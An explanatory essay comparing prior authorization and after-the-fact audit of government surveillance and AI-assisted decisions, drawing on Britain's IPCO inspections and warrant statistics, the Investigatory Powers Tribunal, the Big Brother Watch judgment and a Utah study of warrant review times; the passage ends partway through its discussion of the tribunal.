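# Prior authorization and after-the-fact audit of consequential government AI actions

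## The two kinds of check and the failures they are meant to catch

Governments use artificial intelligence in decisions that can change a person's life. Intelligence agencies use it to sort intercepted messages, police forces match faces in the street against a watchlist, welfare offices calculate debts automatically, and armed forces use AI to propose targets. A legislature that wants independent control over such actions can forbid an agency to act until an outsider has agreed, as the law does with search warrants, or let the agency act and give outsiders the power to examine the results and order corrections. Many countries do some of both.

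The choice between prior authorization and after-the-fact audit is much older than AI, and a good part of the evidence comes from ordinary warrants and audits. AI makes the choice harder because one system can make more decisions in a week than any judge could read, and because a system that worked well when it was approved may work differently a year later.

### Who checks, what they see and what they can order

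Prior authorization is approval that an agency must get from someone independent of it before it acts. The agency applies for this approval, so the approver works mostly from the agency's own account. For an American search warrant, that account is an officer's sworn statement. The approver can refuse or narrow the request before anyone is affected.

In supervision during operation, an independent body checks an action while it is under way and can stop it. The supervisor chooses when to check and can examine what the agency is doing as well as what it proposed. Finland set up such a body, the Intelligence Ombudsman, in 2019. According to *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023), a survey by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the ombudsman can order an end to surveillance it considers unlawful. It can also halt a technique that a court has authorised and send the matter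 back to that court.

After-the-fact audit is any independent examination of an action that is under way or finished. It can happen during supervision, but an auditor need not have the power to stop the action. Audit covers inspection, complaint and remedy, and a country can have one of these without the others.

Inspectors start inspections themselves. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), described how this worked under Britain's Interception of Communications Commissioner, a forerunner of today's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). In 2016 the commissioner's inspectors examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year. They picked a sample across types of crime and threat, read the files, including analysts' written reasons, and interviewed staff. Officials had a legal duty to hand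 over whatever the commissioner needed. The inspectors could make formal recommendations, and the agency had two months to report back on them.

A complaint starts with a person who suspects a wrong but usually knows the least about it. It can achieve little unless the body that hears it can demand the agency's files. A remedy is what that body can order once it has found a wrong. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, can award compensation, cancel a warrant and require an agency to destroy records. A parliamentary committee in Bulgaria could order nothing in individual cases, a weakness that the Strasbourg judges criticised in 2022, according to FRA. *10 Standards for Oversight and Transparency of National Intelligence Services* (Eskens, van Daalen and van Eijk, 2016) recommends that bodies that check a measure before or during its use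 should be able to prevent or end it, and that there should be power afterwards to declare it unlawful and give redress.

### What there is to check

The simplest check covers one action against one person, as when a judge decides whether the police may search a particular flat. In surveillance law, the usual test is necessity and proportionality, meaning that the intrusion must be needed for a lawful aim and no greater than that aim justifies.

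System approval is permission for an agency to use an AI system at all, as distinct from approval of a single action. FRA (2017) described how France requires both for automated processing that looks for terrorist threats in communications. An expert commission gives the prime minister its opinion on the processing and its parameters, has permanent access to it, and is told of every modification. The first authorisation lasts two months. A renewal request must state how many relevant targets the processing found and analyse their relevance. If the processing points to a threat, the commission gives a further opinion before the prime minister authorises anyone to identify the person. Until 2021 the prime minister could overrule the commission. Since then, a negative opinion has blocked the measure unless France's highest administrative court decides otherwise.

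Britain has something looser, IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework*, which lists questions to ask about an AI model at four stages, from concept and development to operation and the use of its results. The panel that wrote it advises judges but cannot bind them, and IPCO states that the document is not its policy.

Automated systems can also produce a stream of decisions. If a welfare agency's software sends out thousands of debt letters a week, nobody will approve each one, but an examiner can look at many letters together to find out how many are wrong, who receives the wrong ones and whether the errors share a cause. Surveillance produces streams too. The British government told the European Court of Human Rights that its analysts might run many thousands of queries a week on the communications data (who contacted whom, when and from where) of people thought to be in the United Kingdom, and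 argued that a minister could not feasibly certify each one.

### Nine failures, and which check should catch them

Government actions go wrong in distinct ways, and for each there is some reason to expect one kind of check to work better than the other. Real cases may contradict these predictions.

1. An unjustified request. The agency asks to do something that its own stated facts do not support. Prior authorization should catch this, because the weakness is there on the page and a refusal spares the target entirely.
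2. A request resting on false or missing facts. The approver sees what the applicant wrote, so a plausible falsehood should pass. Audit has the better chance, since inspectors can compare the application with the agency's files and with what the action turned up.
3. Action beyond the approved limits. The breach comes after the approver has finished. Supervision should catch it, or an inspection of the logs.
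4. Mishandling of data or outputs afterwards. Staff keep material too long or pass it to people who should not have it. An approver can set conditions in advance, but somebody has to go back and see whether the agency kept them.
5. Gradual change in how a system behaves. New data or a new mix of cases can shift a system's errors without anyone deciding that they should. A single approval at launch should miss this. Supervision should do better, and so should approvals that expire, as the French ones do. A duty to report modifications helps only with changes that somebody made on purpose.
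6. Action with no request at all. An approver cannot refuse an application that nobody files. Discovery depends on inspection, or on people outside the official system: FRA points to the part that journalists and civil society groups played in the revelations about the Pegasus spyware.
7. A fault repeated across thousands of decisions. If the fault lies in the rule itself, system approval should find it before launch. If it shows only in the results, the job falls to an auditor who looks across cases. A body that hears complaints one at a time might correct each of them and never notice the common cause.
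8. Harm that cannot be undone. Only a check that comes before the act, or in time to stop it, can help the victim. An audit may still protect the next person.
9. Harm the victim never learns of. Complaint should fail here almost by definition. Prior authorization and inspection do not need the victim to know anything.

American search warrants cast doubt on the first prediction. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) studied more than 33,000 warrant applications that police filed electronically in Utah over three years. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and over 93% on the first attempt. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, read and approved one application in ten within sixty seconds.

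The approval rate alone proves little. Officers who expect a judge to read their applications may not submit weak ones, and the French commission says it rarely refuses requests because the intelligence services understand the law well. The short review times are harder to dismiss, and they are not new. An American study of 84 warrant proceedings, published in 1985, found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the 2025 article contained inaccuracies and had methodological problems. Even allowing for that, prior authorization can catch an unjustified request only if the approver has time to read it and reason to doubt it.

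The killing of Breonna Taylor in Louisville, Kentucky, also bears on the second and eighth predictions. In March 2020 police with a warrant broke down her door and shot her, though she was not a suspect in their investigation. De Figueiredo and colleagues write that later investigations showed the officers who applied for the warrant had lied under oath. As one would expect, the judge who approved the warrant missed the falsehood, and investigators found it only after her death. (A federal judge later ruled that her boyfriend's actions, rather than the warrant, led to her death.) But the application also contained little or no evidence to justify entering by force without warning, which the approving judge could have seen by reading it. According to press reports, that judge signed five such warrants in twelve minutes.

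### The European standard: *Big Brother Watch*

The 2021 judgment in *Big Brother Watch* is the leading European statement of how these checks should fit together. The case concerned bulk interception by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ took in the traffic on chosen communications links (bearers), and computers filtered it with search terms (selectors). Analysts could examine only what the filters had picked out. A "strong" selector, such as an email address, points to a particular person. The arrangement resembles many uses of AI, with one approval at the top and a great many automated selections beneath it, though the judges were not ruling on AI as such.

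The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". The agency must assess at every stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and the operation must be subject to supervision and to independent review afterwards.

It wants all of these because surveillance is secret and can become more intrusive as it proceeds. People under secret surveillance cannot object when it is ordered or while it runs, so the procedures have to protect them in their absence. Afterwards they can hardly go to court unless somebody tells them about the surveillance, or unless the court will hear anyone who merely suspects it. The intrusion is slight when a computer takes in a message and discards it, but greatest when an analyst reads one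 person's correspondence. Because that may happen long after the approver has signed, approval alone is not enough.

The judges also said what each check needs to work. The approver need not be a judge but must be independent of the executive, and must know the purpose of the operation and the bearers it is likely to use. The court accepted that listing every selector in advance might be unworkable, so it asked for the categories instead. For strong selectors, it wanted someone inside the agency to verify the justification beforehand. Supervisors need detailed records of each stage. The body that reviews complaints must give reasoned, binding decisions and have the power to stop unlawful interception and have the material destroyed.

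In Britain's case, the court found the commissioner's supervision independent and effective and called the tribunal a robust remedy. But a government minister alone had issued the warrants, the applications had not named categories of selectors, and nobody had checked strong selectors before analysts used them. The judges held that the later checks were "not sufficient to counterbalance" these gaps in the early ones, and they unanimously found a violation of the right to private life.

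The European Court of Human Rights had taken a different view in 2018, when a smaller chamber decided the same case. The majority then did not think independent prior approval was essential, given the quality of British oversight. Judge Koskelo disagreed in a separate opinion. The majority had reasoned that judicial approval would not be a sufficient safeguard, but Koskelo replied that it could still be necessary. She argued that good review afterwards could not make up for leaving approval wholly to the executive, especially because secrecy keeps most people from ever using that review.

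In 2021 three judges, Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, wanted to go further than the Grand Chamber, which had assessed the British system as a whole. That approach allows a strength in one place to offset a weakness in another, but the judges wrote that a minimum safeguard "can never be offset". They added that prior approval fails when the criteria are vague, because the approver has nothing definite to test a request against, and they doubted that an official could judge a colleague's request impartially.

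Their position is stronger where the two checks catch different failures, because even skilled inspection cannot restore the privacy that an unjustified warrant took away. The majority's approach is easier to defend where the checks catch the same failures. The judgment does not show how far they overlap, because the court did not measure what each check had caught. Another judge, Pinto de Albuquerque, complained that the court had ruled without learning how many selectors or bearers GCHQ used.

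Sweden lost a parallel case in the European Court of Human Rights on the same day, *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), for nearly the opposite reasons. The judges approved of the early stages of the Swedish system. A special court authorised each operation after hearing a representative for privacy interests, and an inspectorate had carried out 102 inspections in eight years. But the judges faulted the later review, because the same inspectorate also handled complaints, so it might have to judge its own supervision, and it told complainants only that it had investigated. They also faulted the Swedish rules on destroying data and on sharing it abroad, so the ruling can't be attributed to weak later review alone.

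Both countries have since filled the gaps. Britain's newer law requires a judge to approve a minister's warrant before it takes effect, and analysts now need a second person's agreement before they first target an identifiable individual, according to the Council of Europe's *United Kingdom* notice of December 2024. The notice also announced the end of international monitoring of the case. Sweden added an independent system of later review in 2024, and the Council of Europe's *Sweden* notice announced the end of monitoring there in June 2025.

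## Britain's warrants and inspections

Britain's present system dates from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which Parliament passed while *Big Brother Watch* was still before the European court. The Act required a judge to approve the use of the most intrusive surveillance powers in advance. It also set up a single commissioner, whose office, IPCO, approves the use of these powers and inspects it afterwards. IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities, from MI5, the domestic security service, to local councils.

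### A hacking warrant, step by step

Suppose MI5 wants to hack a suspect's phone. British law calls this "equipment interference", and the UK Government's *Equipment Interference Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the procedure. An officer writes an application that describes the target, the type of device and what MI5 proposes to do to it. The officer must explain what the information would add to the investigation, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whose privacy would suffer besides the target's (a family may share the phone). The application also covers the risk that the hack will leave the device open to other intruders. Officers must make all reasonable efforts to take account of information that weakens their case. This duty is very important because everyone who approves the warrant will start from the officer's account.

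More than one official inside MI5 reviews the application before it goes to a Secretary of State, a senior government minister. The minister decides whether the hack is necessary and proportionate and whether there are adequate safeguards for the material. A senior official may sign the warrant if the minister is away, but the minister must personally make the decision. When the police want to hack a phone, a chief constable takes the minister's place. The chief constable must also consider whether the officers have enough training and whether the technique has been adequately tested for the proposed use.

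In the second half of the double lock, a Judicial Commissioner reads the same application and reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using the principles of judicial review. A court applying those principles usually asks only whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether the judge would have made it. The code adds that the judge must look closely enough to satisfy the Act's general duties on privacy. Judges can demand more information. A judge who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then drop the warrant or ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who heads IPCO, to decide. The Act allows no further appeal.

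In urgent cases, MI5 can act before a Judicial Commissioner has approved the warrant. The code gives two grounds for this: an imminent threat to life or of serious harm, and an opportunity that will soon pass, such as a shipment of drugs about to enter the country. The commissioner must review the warrant within three working days after the day of issue. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can and may be ordered to destroy what it has collected. In these cases the double lock works as an early audit, since a refusal comes after the intrusion has begun. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), 565 of that year's 3,028 hacking authorisations were urgent, almost one in five, compared with 264 of 3,058 for interception.

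An ordinary hacking warrant lasts six months, and a judge must also approve any renewal. Before an undercover police officer's deployment can run beyond twelve months, IPCO inspects the operation and writes a report, and a Judicial Commissioner decides whether it may continue. The report should give the commissioner an account from outside the police, which a first application lacks.

Some warrants do not name their targets. A "thematic" warrant can cover a group of people who share an activity. If the agency cannot reasonably name them all, it may act against anyone who fits the description, and its staff can add phone numbers and email addresses without going back to a judge. In 2023 IPCO reviewed these warrants because agencies were interpreting the legal categories differently. It sent its findings to the Home Office, the interior ministry, in 2024 and was still waiting for further views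 when it wrote its annual report.

### How inspectors choose files, and when a victim hears of an error

IPCO's inspectors read files and interview staff, as their predecessors did in 2016. According to IPCO's *Carrying out an inspection*, they may also examine samples of the material an agency has collected, and they check whether the agency has kept or deleted it as the rules require.

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024. Inspectors read more where the risk was higher. They examined all four authorisations for the use of children as informants, and they scrutinise every request for communications data that concerns a journalist. In a special review of undercover policing, they visited every unit in the country but examined only a selection of operations. Councils, which use few covert powers, send a written account of their compliance, which IPCO uses to decide whether to inspect them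 in person.

Choosing files this way focuses inspectors' effort where a mistake would do the most harm. It is less useful for estimating how often mistakes happen, which would take a random sample. Inspectors examined 61% of warrants in 2016, but the 2024 report has no comparable figure, so an outsider cannot tell how likely a given file is to be read again.

Agencies must report their own errors, and IPCO says most of the errors it learns of are self-reported. The three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. The rise is hard to interpret because much of it came from MI5, where errors in the use of bulk personal datasets (large collections of information about mostly innocent people) rose from 43 to 113 after the agency tightened its internal audits. Most of those were typing mistakes. IPCO was more worried about the National Crime Agency, whose errors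 in handling intercepted material rose from 18 to 47 and showed no sign of falling by the end of the year.

There were 1,730 reportable errors involving communications data, about one for every 200 authorisations. An error is reportable if it led an authority to obtain data wrongly. Most came from a wrong digit or letter in a phone number or address.

The Commissioner must tell the person affected by an error only if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. In 2024 no error met this test. IPCO investigated nine communications-data cases that might have met it. In four of them, police went to the wrong address. Three of those visits were attempts to find someone at risk. In the fourth, part of a child-grooming investigation, officers questioned people with no connection to the case because the internet address they were relying on was missing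 some digits. The telecommunications company had pointed this out in a note attached to the data. IPCO decided that the people questioned had not suffered significant prejudice or harm.

Telecommunications companies caused 360 of the 1,730 errors, and the duty to notify does not apply to those, however bad the result. The absence of serious errors therefore means only that no mistake met a high threshold. People who had police at the door knew that something had happened, but someone whose phone records the police obtained through a mistyped number would probably never find out. Inspections can uncover harms that victims don't know about, but in Britain the victims rarely learn what was found.

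### Is the judge a rubber stamp?

Judicial Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024. The table adds up the applications that a judge considered and could refuse, which is the right total to compare with the refusals. IPCO's total of 363,656 warrants and authorisations is too broad because judges never see most of them.

| Type of application | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Interception warrants | 3,059 | 1 |
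| Hacking warrants | 3,036 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance (in homes and private vehicles) | 515 | 0 |
| Warrants to examine material already collected in bulk | 209 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 159 | 1 |
| Requests to keep legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |
| Bulk interception, bulk hacking and bulk communications data | 80 | 0 |
| Requests to identify journalists' sources | 13 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7,215** | **13** |

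That is a refusal rate of about 0.2%. The low rate doesn't by itself show that judges approve requests without scrutiny, because they can stop a bad request without refusing it outright. Judges asked the applicant for clarification in 93 cases, and in most of these the agency supplied enough information or revised the application until a judge could approve it.

The refusal rate for communications data requests understates how often reviewers find problems with them. IPCO's own staff decide most of these requests, without a judge. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions and rejected only 65 applications, but they sent back 29,129, or 9%, for more work. The most common reason was that the applicant had not shown the request to be necessary, and necessity and proportionality together made up 30% of the reasons staff recorded.

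The judges cannot be credited with the same record. Their 93 queries amount to 1.3% of the applications they considered. Warrant applications may be better prepared, since several officials and a minister have seen them first, or the judges may be more deferential. The figures fit either explanation.

Defenders can also point to some British evidence of deterrence. Shortly before a new kind of authorisation for datasets came into force in 2024, the intelligence agencies asked IPCO to look at draft applications, and IPCO raised concerns about how they had defined the categories of data. Exchanges like this don't appear in refusal statistics. But deterrence depends on agencies believing that somebody will read their applications closely.

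The Utah study described earlier suggests that this cannot be taken for granted. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the study used records from the state's electronic warrant platform to measure the time between a judge opening an application and approving it. The median was three minutes. After accounting for the applications' length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many of the approved warrants carefully, or in full. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) counts four empirical studies of the subject in 45 years, so the results from one American state carry more weight than they ideally should.

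IPCO does not publish reading times, but its staffing figures allow a rough estimate. Until October 2024 it had 15 Judicial Commissioners, each working 90 days a year. Besides the 7,215 applications, they carried out 3,265 reviews under a data-sharing agreement with the United States. If they had worked seven-hour days and done nothing else, they would have had about 54 minutes for each item. IPCO has since cut the numbers to 13 judges and 80 days, which would leave about 42 minutes each for the same number of items. The judges have other duties, including inspections, so the real figure must be lower. They still seem to have time for a proper reading, which is some reason to think that Britain differs from Utah, but the estimate does not show whether they use that time.

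Time to review a request does not help much if the request is too vague to test. Each bulk warrant lists the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the material, and the intelligence agencies cite the full range of purposes in the vast majority of these warrants. No agency has ever applied to modify a purpose. IPCO has been asking the government whether the list for bulk interception could be more specific, though it accepts that agencies may need broad terms to respond to a sudden crisis. Three of the Strasbourg judges warned about this weakness in 2021.

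The case for prior approval is therefore strong for phone and internet records, where thousands of poorly justified requests were sent back. For warrants, the case rests more on trust. A better test would be for a second judge to reread a random sample of approved applications without knowing the first judge's decision. Inspectors do something a little similar when they review old files, but they work for the same organisation as the judges, and Judicial Commissioners now join some inspections. IPCO sees advantages in having judges take part, since they learn how operations work and can challenge agencies directly. The drawback is that inspectors who find a warrant unjustified are also faulting a colleague's decision. The Strasbourg court objected to a similar overlap in the work of Sweden's inspectorate.

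### What only the later checks found

No approver could have seen several of the problems in the 2024 report. MI5 discovered that it had not shut off a covert camera when the authorisation ran out. It reviewed its other cameras and found ten more cases where the camera had kept taking pictures too long or staff had been slow to cancel the authorisation. MI5 reported them all, restricted access to the images and marked them for erasure. This was action beyond the approved limits and, as one would expect, MI5 found it by checking what it had actually done.

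In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their laptops, tablets and USB sticks, especially those that might hold surveillance material. Both agencies were missing a considerable number of devices. Some may have held top-secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO blamed poor records of who had taken and returned each device. Both agencies have since tightened their procedures.

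The housing ministry's use of covert sources is the clearest example of a public body acting without requesting authorisation. A unit in the ministry was investigating building owners who had failed to replace unsafe cladding, and in 2022 and 2023 it hired contractors to gather intelligence. The contractors used intermediaries, who questioned 17 people in the residential leasehold business under a cover story. Neither the intermediaries nor the people they questioned knew that the client was the government. The ministry had no procedures for authorising covert sources, and it could not have authorised them properly because the regulations had never named an official there with the power to do so. Someone inside the ministry raised concerns in July 2023, and the ministry reported the matter to IPCO in October. The ministry held so little information about the operation that IPCO had to get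 the details from the contractors.

Inspectors themselves found a problem at MI5 that looks more like a disagreement about the law. MI5 had arrangements with companies that supplied data voluntarily, and GCHQ interpreted the rules as MI5 did. Under the code of practice then in force, agencies were not supposed to invite telecommunications companies to hand over communications data by relying on exemptions in data protection law. The agencies argued that they needed no exemption, because legislation already made it public that such sharing was possible. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, thought it "wholly unrealistic" to expect people to learn this from complex statutes, and he ruled that both agencies had made an error. He also accepted that strict obedience to the rule would be unworkable, and the government removed it from the code in June 2025.

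One case goes against the prediction that prior approval will catch a request that is weak on its face. The prison service obtained an authorisation for intrusive surveillance with an application that did not clearly describe the equipment or where it would go, and gave too little detail to show necessity and proportionality. Officials had reportedly briefed the Secretary of State in person. IPCO criticised these faults in a later review, but does not say whether a judge had seen the application first.

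Inspectors found only some of these problems directly. MI5 and the housing ministry reported the problems with the cameras and the covert sources after looking into their own conduct. IPCO takes this as a sign of a healthy culture, but it also means that the audit depends heavily on the agencies' honesty, which there are reasons to doubt. In July 2026, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced that an inquiry into false evidence given to two courts in cases about an MI5 informant had found serious and systemic failures in MI5's conduct. MI5's unlawful storage of surveillance data, which later led to a tribunal case, had raised similar doubts.

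Inspectors also need to see the files. In November 2023, they inspected the Foreign Office's applications for authorisations that let intelligence agencies carry out acts abroad, and noticed that some referred to documents they had not seen. There were 92 of these authorisations in 2024. Ministers issue them without a Judicial Commissioner's approval, so inspection is the main independent check on their use. The Foreign Office refused to hand over the documents. On 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary confirmed the refusal, saying the documents were outside IPCO's remit and a summary was enough.

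No public authority had ever refused the Commissioner a document before. Leveson reviewed the decision, concluded that the Foreign Secretary was wrong, and used his legal power to compel disclosure to make a formal request to the new Foreign Secretary. IPCO received the documents in September 2024, about ten months after the inspection. Because Leveson made the formal request after a change of government, nobody can know how the previous Foreign Secretary would have responded to it.

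Some newer powers may be impossible to audit. Since 2025 the intelligence agencies have needed a warrant under the double lock to examine certain datasets that outside organisations hold. IPCO has warned that checking afterwards what an agency looked at may often be technically impossible, or undesirable because it would leave a trail showing whom the agency was interested in. Oversight then has to rely mostly on prior approval, but the judge may not have a full picture, since the agency itself often knows little about what the dataset contains.

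### Where AI comes in

So far, this system has dealt with AI mainly through inspection. In March 2025, IPCO published its "scope of interest" in AI, citing two main concerns: that AI may allow agencies to investigate more people, and that it may change how far they intrude on the privacy of targets and bystanders (IPCO 2025). The scope covers tools that analyse collected data, help carry out an operation, or manage what an agency keeps and deletes. It includes AI features in ordinary commercial software, which an agency might not think of as surveillance tools.

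The scope also covers AI that helps officers prepare applications, which could affect both checks. If a tool writes a fluent application containing a factual error, the judge is no better placed to notice it than if a person had written it. Faster drafting could also mean more applications, when requests for communications data are already growing by about 10% a year and IPCO's budget is shrinking.

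At inspections, IPCO uses the scope as the basis for discussing how an agency is using AI. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, which IPCO also calls its AI assessment framework, contains the kind of question that might come up. Before anyone builds a model, the panel would ask what harm its false alarms and missed cases could do, and who may change its settings. Once the model is in use, the panel would ask whether the data still match those used in training and testing, whether results arrive too fast for people to check, and whether one model's output goes straight into a second model without a person seeing it. The panel also asks who decides how often to retrain and retest a model and who makes sure that it happens, which is the right question for catching a gradual change in behaviour. The aid's questions have no right or wrong answers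 and no pass mark, and the aid does not replace the legal test of proportionality.

IPCO describes no approval that an agency must obtain before it starts using an AI tool, though a judge may consider one indirectly. An application for a hacking warrant should explain how the agency will keep the intrusion proportionate, for example by filtering the material before anyone examines it, and that filter might use AI. A warrant can also cover the testing and development of hacking techniques. When the police apply, the chief constable must consider whether a technique has been adequately tested, and that duty would presumably extend to techniques that rely on AI. Each of these concerns a particular warrant, and none amounts to the system approval that France requires for its automated searches for terrorist threats.

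The closest British equivalent concerns training data. Under a law passed in 2024, agencies can use a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The government's draft code suggested that using data to build and test machine-learning models might be relevant to deciding whether a dataset qualifies. IPCO agreed that the intended use matters, but warned that it could count against a dataset, depending on what the model is for. A Judicial Commissioner would have to approve any such category of datasets. This approval is a prior check on what goes into a model, but it does not cover how well the model works or what the agency later does with it.

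Inspectors are therefore largely responsible for catching gradual changes in a model and faults repeated across thousands of results. Members of the Technology Advisory Panel can help, and in 2024 they joined inspections at all three intelligence agencies, the National Crime Agency and two police forces. But the annual report for that year describes no fault that an inspection found in an AI tool. IPCO promised more on AI in its report for 2025. In August 2026, the latest report on IPCO's *Annual Reports* page was the one for 2024, published in December 2025.

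## Britain's complaints tribunal and its remedies

Unlike IPCO, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal acts when somebody complains. Parliament created it in 2000 to give people who suspect unlawful surveillance an effective remedy in a British court. It replaced several older bodies, including the Interception of Communications Tribunal, which never sat in public and never upheld a complaint, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*.

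### Who can complain and what they must show

Anyone can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal free of charge. Singh, a senior judge who had just finished seven years as the tribunal's president, wrote in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025) that roughly a third of complaints were against law enforcement agencies, a third against the intelligence services, and a third against councils and other public authorities. The tribunal is the only court that can hear human rights claims against MI5, GCHQ or MI6 (the foreign intelligence service).

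A complainant often needs only to describe what happened to the best of their knowledge or belief, without supplying evidence, and the tribunal then investigates. Authorities must by law give it the documents it requires. It can also send IPCO's inspectors to check an authority's answer, without warning if necessary. In one case a police force told the tribunal that it held no relevant information, so inspectors went to the force's offices, interviewed staff and reviewed the records.

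The tribunal can still dismiss a complaint without investigating it. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes* defines a "frivolous" complaint as one that lacks foundation and a "vexatious" one as one that repeats an already hopeless complaint. Complaints must normally be made within a year of the conduct, but the tribunal can extend this limit, which matters a great deal when the conduct was secret.

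### Open and closed hearings

The tribunal decides most cases on paper. When it holds a hearing, it must try to do so in public and with the complainant present, but its rules forbid it to release information that would damage national security. It therefore hears secret evidence in closed session, without the complainant or the complainant's lawyers.

To reduce the unfairness, the tribunal can appoint a barrister known as counsel to the tribunal. Counsel reads the secret documents, argues for releasing them or a summary of them, cross-examines the agency's witnesses and makes sure the judges hear all the relevant arguments. Singh compares the role to that of counsel at a public inquiry. Counsel assists the judges and does not represent the complainant, who never hears the agency's secret account and so cannot point out errors in it.

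Much of the secrecy comes from a government policy called "neither confirm nor deny". When asked whether an agency has watched someone, officials will not say, even when the answer is no. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the policy works only if officials apply it consistently. If they denied false claims and stayed silent about true ones, everyone could tell that silence meant a claim was true.

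The tribunal often works from "assumed facts" so that it can hold public hearings without breaking this policy. It assumes the complainant's allegations are true, hears argument in public about whether such conduct would be lawful, and then applies its answer to the real facts in secret. It used this method after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about British and American surveillance. The British government would not confirm the programmes even after the US government had confirmed some of the material. By 2015 the British government had admitted to the powers, and Parliament put them on a clearer legal footing in the 2016 Act.

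A complainant who loses may not learn whether anyone was watching them. The tribunal tells them that it has made "no determination" in their favour, which can mean that nobody was watching or that somebody was watching lawfully. Sometimes it cannot give any reasons.

### What the tribunal can order and how often complainants win

The tribunal can award compensation, cancel warrants, order the destruction of records, or simply declare that an authority broke the law. In some cases it must also report its findings to the prime minister. It cannot declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, as some higher courts can, or order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs.

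Since the end of 2018, either side has been able to appeal on a point of law. Singh knew of only one case that had reached the Court of Appeal in England by November 2025, and the complainants lost it. A complainant who hasn't been given the tribunal's reasons will struggle to identify a legal error, so counsel to the tribunal must point out any arguable error after a hearing that excluded the complainant. Under a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a complainant who has no right of appeal may be able to ask the High Court to review the decision.

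The tribunal received fewer than 100 complaints in 2001, about 250 in 2015 and more than 400 in 2023. It received over 800 in 2024, but more than 400 of those concerned the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017. Singh expected about 450 in 2025.

The tribunal upheld about 5% of the cases it decided between 2012 and 2016, and none of the 583 it decided in 2020 and 2021. In 2025 Singh said that successful cases were relatively few but significant, without giving a figure, and that the tribunal dismisses the vast majority of complaints as frivolous or vexatious.

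These figures are a poor guide to how often agencies break the law. A tribunal that requires so little evidence will attract many people who wrongly believe they are being watched. Most people whom an agency has watched unlawfully don't know it, so they have no reason to complain.

### When the victim does not know

That is the main objection to relying on complaints, and the tribunal's history supports it. According to The Register (2016), the tribunal had upheld no complaints about the intelligence agencies' surveillance until complainants could use the documents Snowden leaked. Complaints also tend to follow the news. The Irish News (2024) reported that complaints naming the Police Service of Northern Ireland rose from nine in 2022 to 16 in 2023, and had reached 33 during 2024, when its surveillance of journalists was attracting attention.

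Police arrested two of those journalists, Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, in August 2018. They had made a documentary about the 1994 murder of six men in a bar in Loughinisland, and the police wanted to know who had leaked them a document. In 2019 the journalists asked the tribunal to find out whether the police had also spied on them.

The police had done so at the time of the arrests, hoping that the journalists would lead them to their source. During the case the two men also learned of intrusions they had no reason to suspect. The Metropolitan Police had obtained their communications data in 2012, and the Northern Ireland force had obtained McCaffrey's in 2013. In December 2024 the tribunal ruled all of this unlawful. It cancelled the 2018 authorisation and ordered the Northern Ireland force to pay each man £4,000. The ruling came six years after the most recent intrusion and twelve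 years after the earliest.

Their case also exposed a weakness in the tribunal's powers. The police disclosed important evidence so late that the tribunal ordered further searches and a written explanation, according to Computer Weekly's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal has no power to award costs against PSNI*. The journalists asked for the costs this had caused them, but the tribunal ruled in 2025 that it had no power to award any. It also refused to award extra compensation to cover them. The judges said there was force in the argument that they needed such a power, especially against authorities that persistently breach their orders, but left the matter to ministers and Parliament.

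Vincent Kearney, a former BBC journalist, learned through evidence in McCaffrey and Birney's case that the authorities had obtained his communications data. Scottish Legal News' *Former BBC journalist awarded £20,000 over unlawful MI5 surveillance* describes seven unlawful operations by police or MI5 between 2006 and 2018. The Northern Ireland police had also compiled a profile of him, including details of his family. MI5 admitted during his case that it had breached his rights, and the two police forces also made concessions.

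In July 2026 the tribunal ordered MI5 and the Northern Ireland police to pay Kearney £10,000 each. The ruling came 20 years after the first operation and eight years after the last. The total is less than £3,000 for each operation. No payment to a journalist can help a source whom the police have already identified. The judges said the law protects journalists' communications for the sake of the public, who need the information, and not for the journalist's personal benefit.

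An independent check in advance might have prevented some of this. For most of those years, police forces could approve their own requests for a journalist's phone records. A Judicial Commissioner must now approve any request that aims to identify a journalist's source.

Defenders of the tribunal have three replies to the objection. The first is its low threshold for complaints. McCaffrey and Birney did not know about the intrusions of 2012 and 2013, but the tribunal's investigation uncovered them. The low threshold helps people who have some reason to be suspicious, but it would not have helped Kearney if two colleagues had not complained before him.

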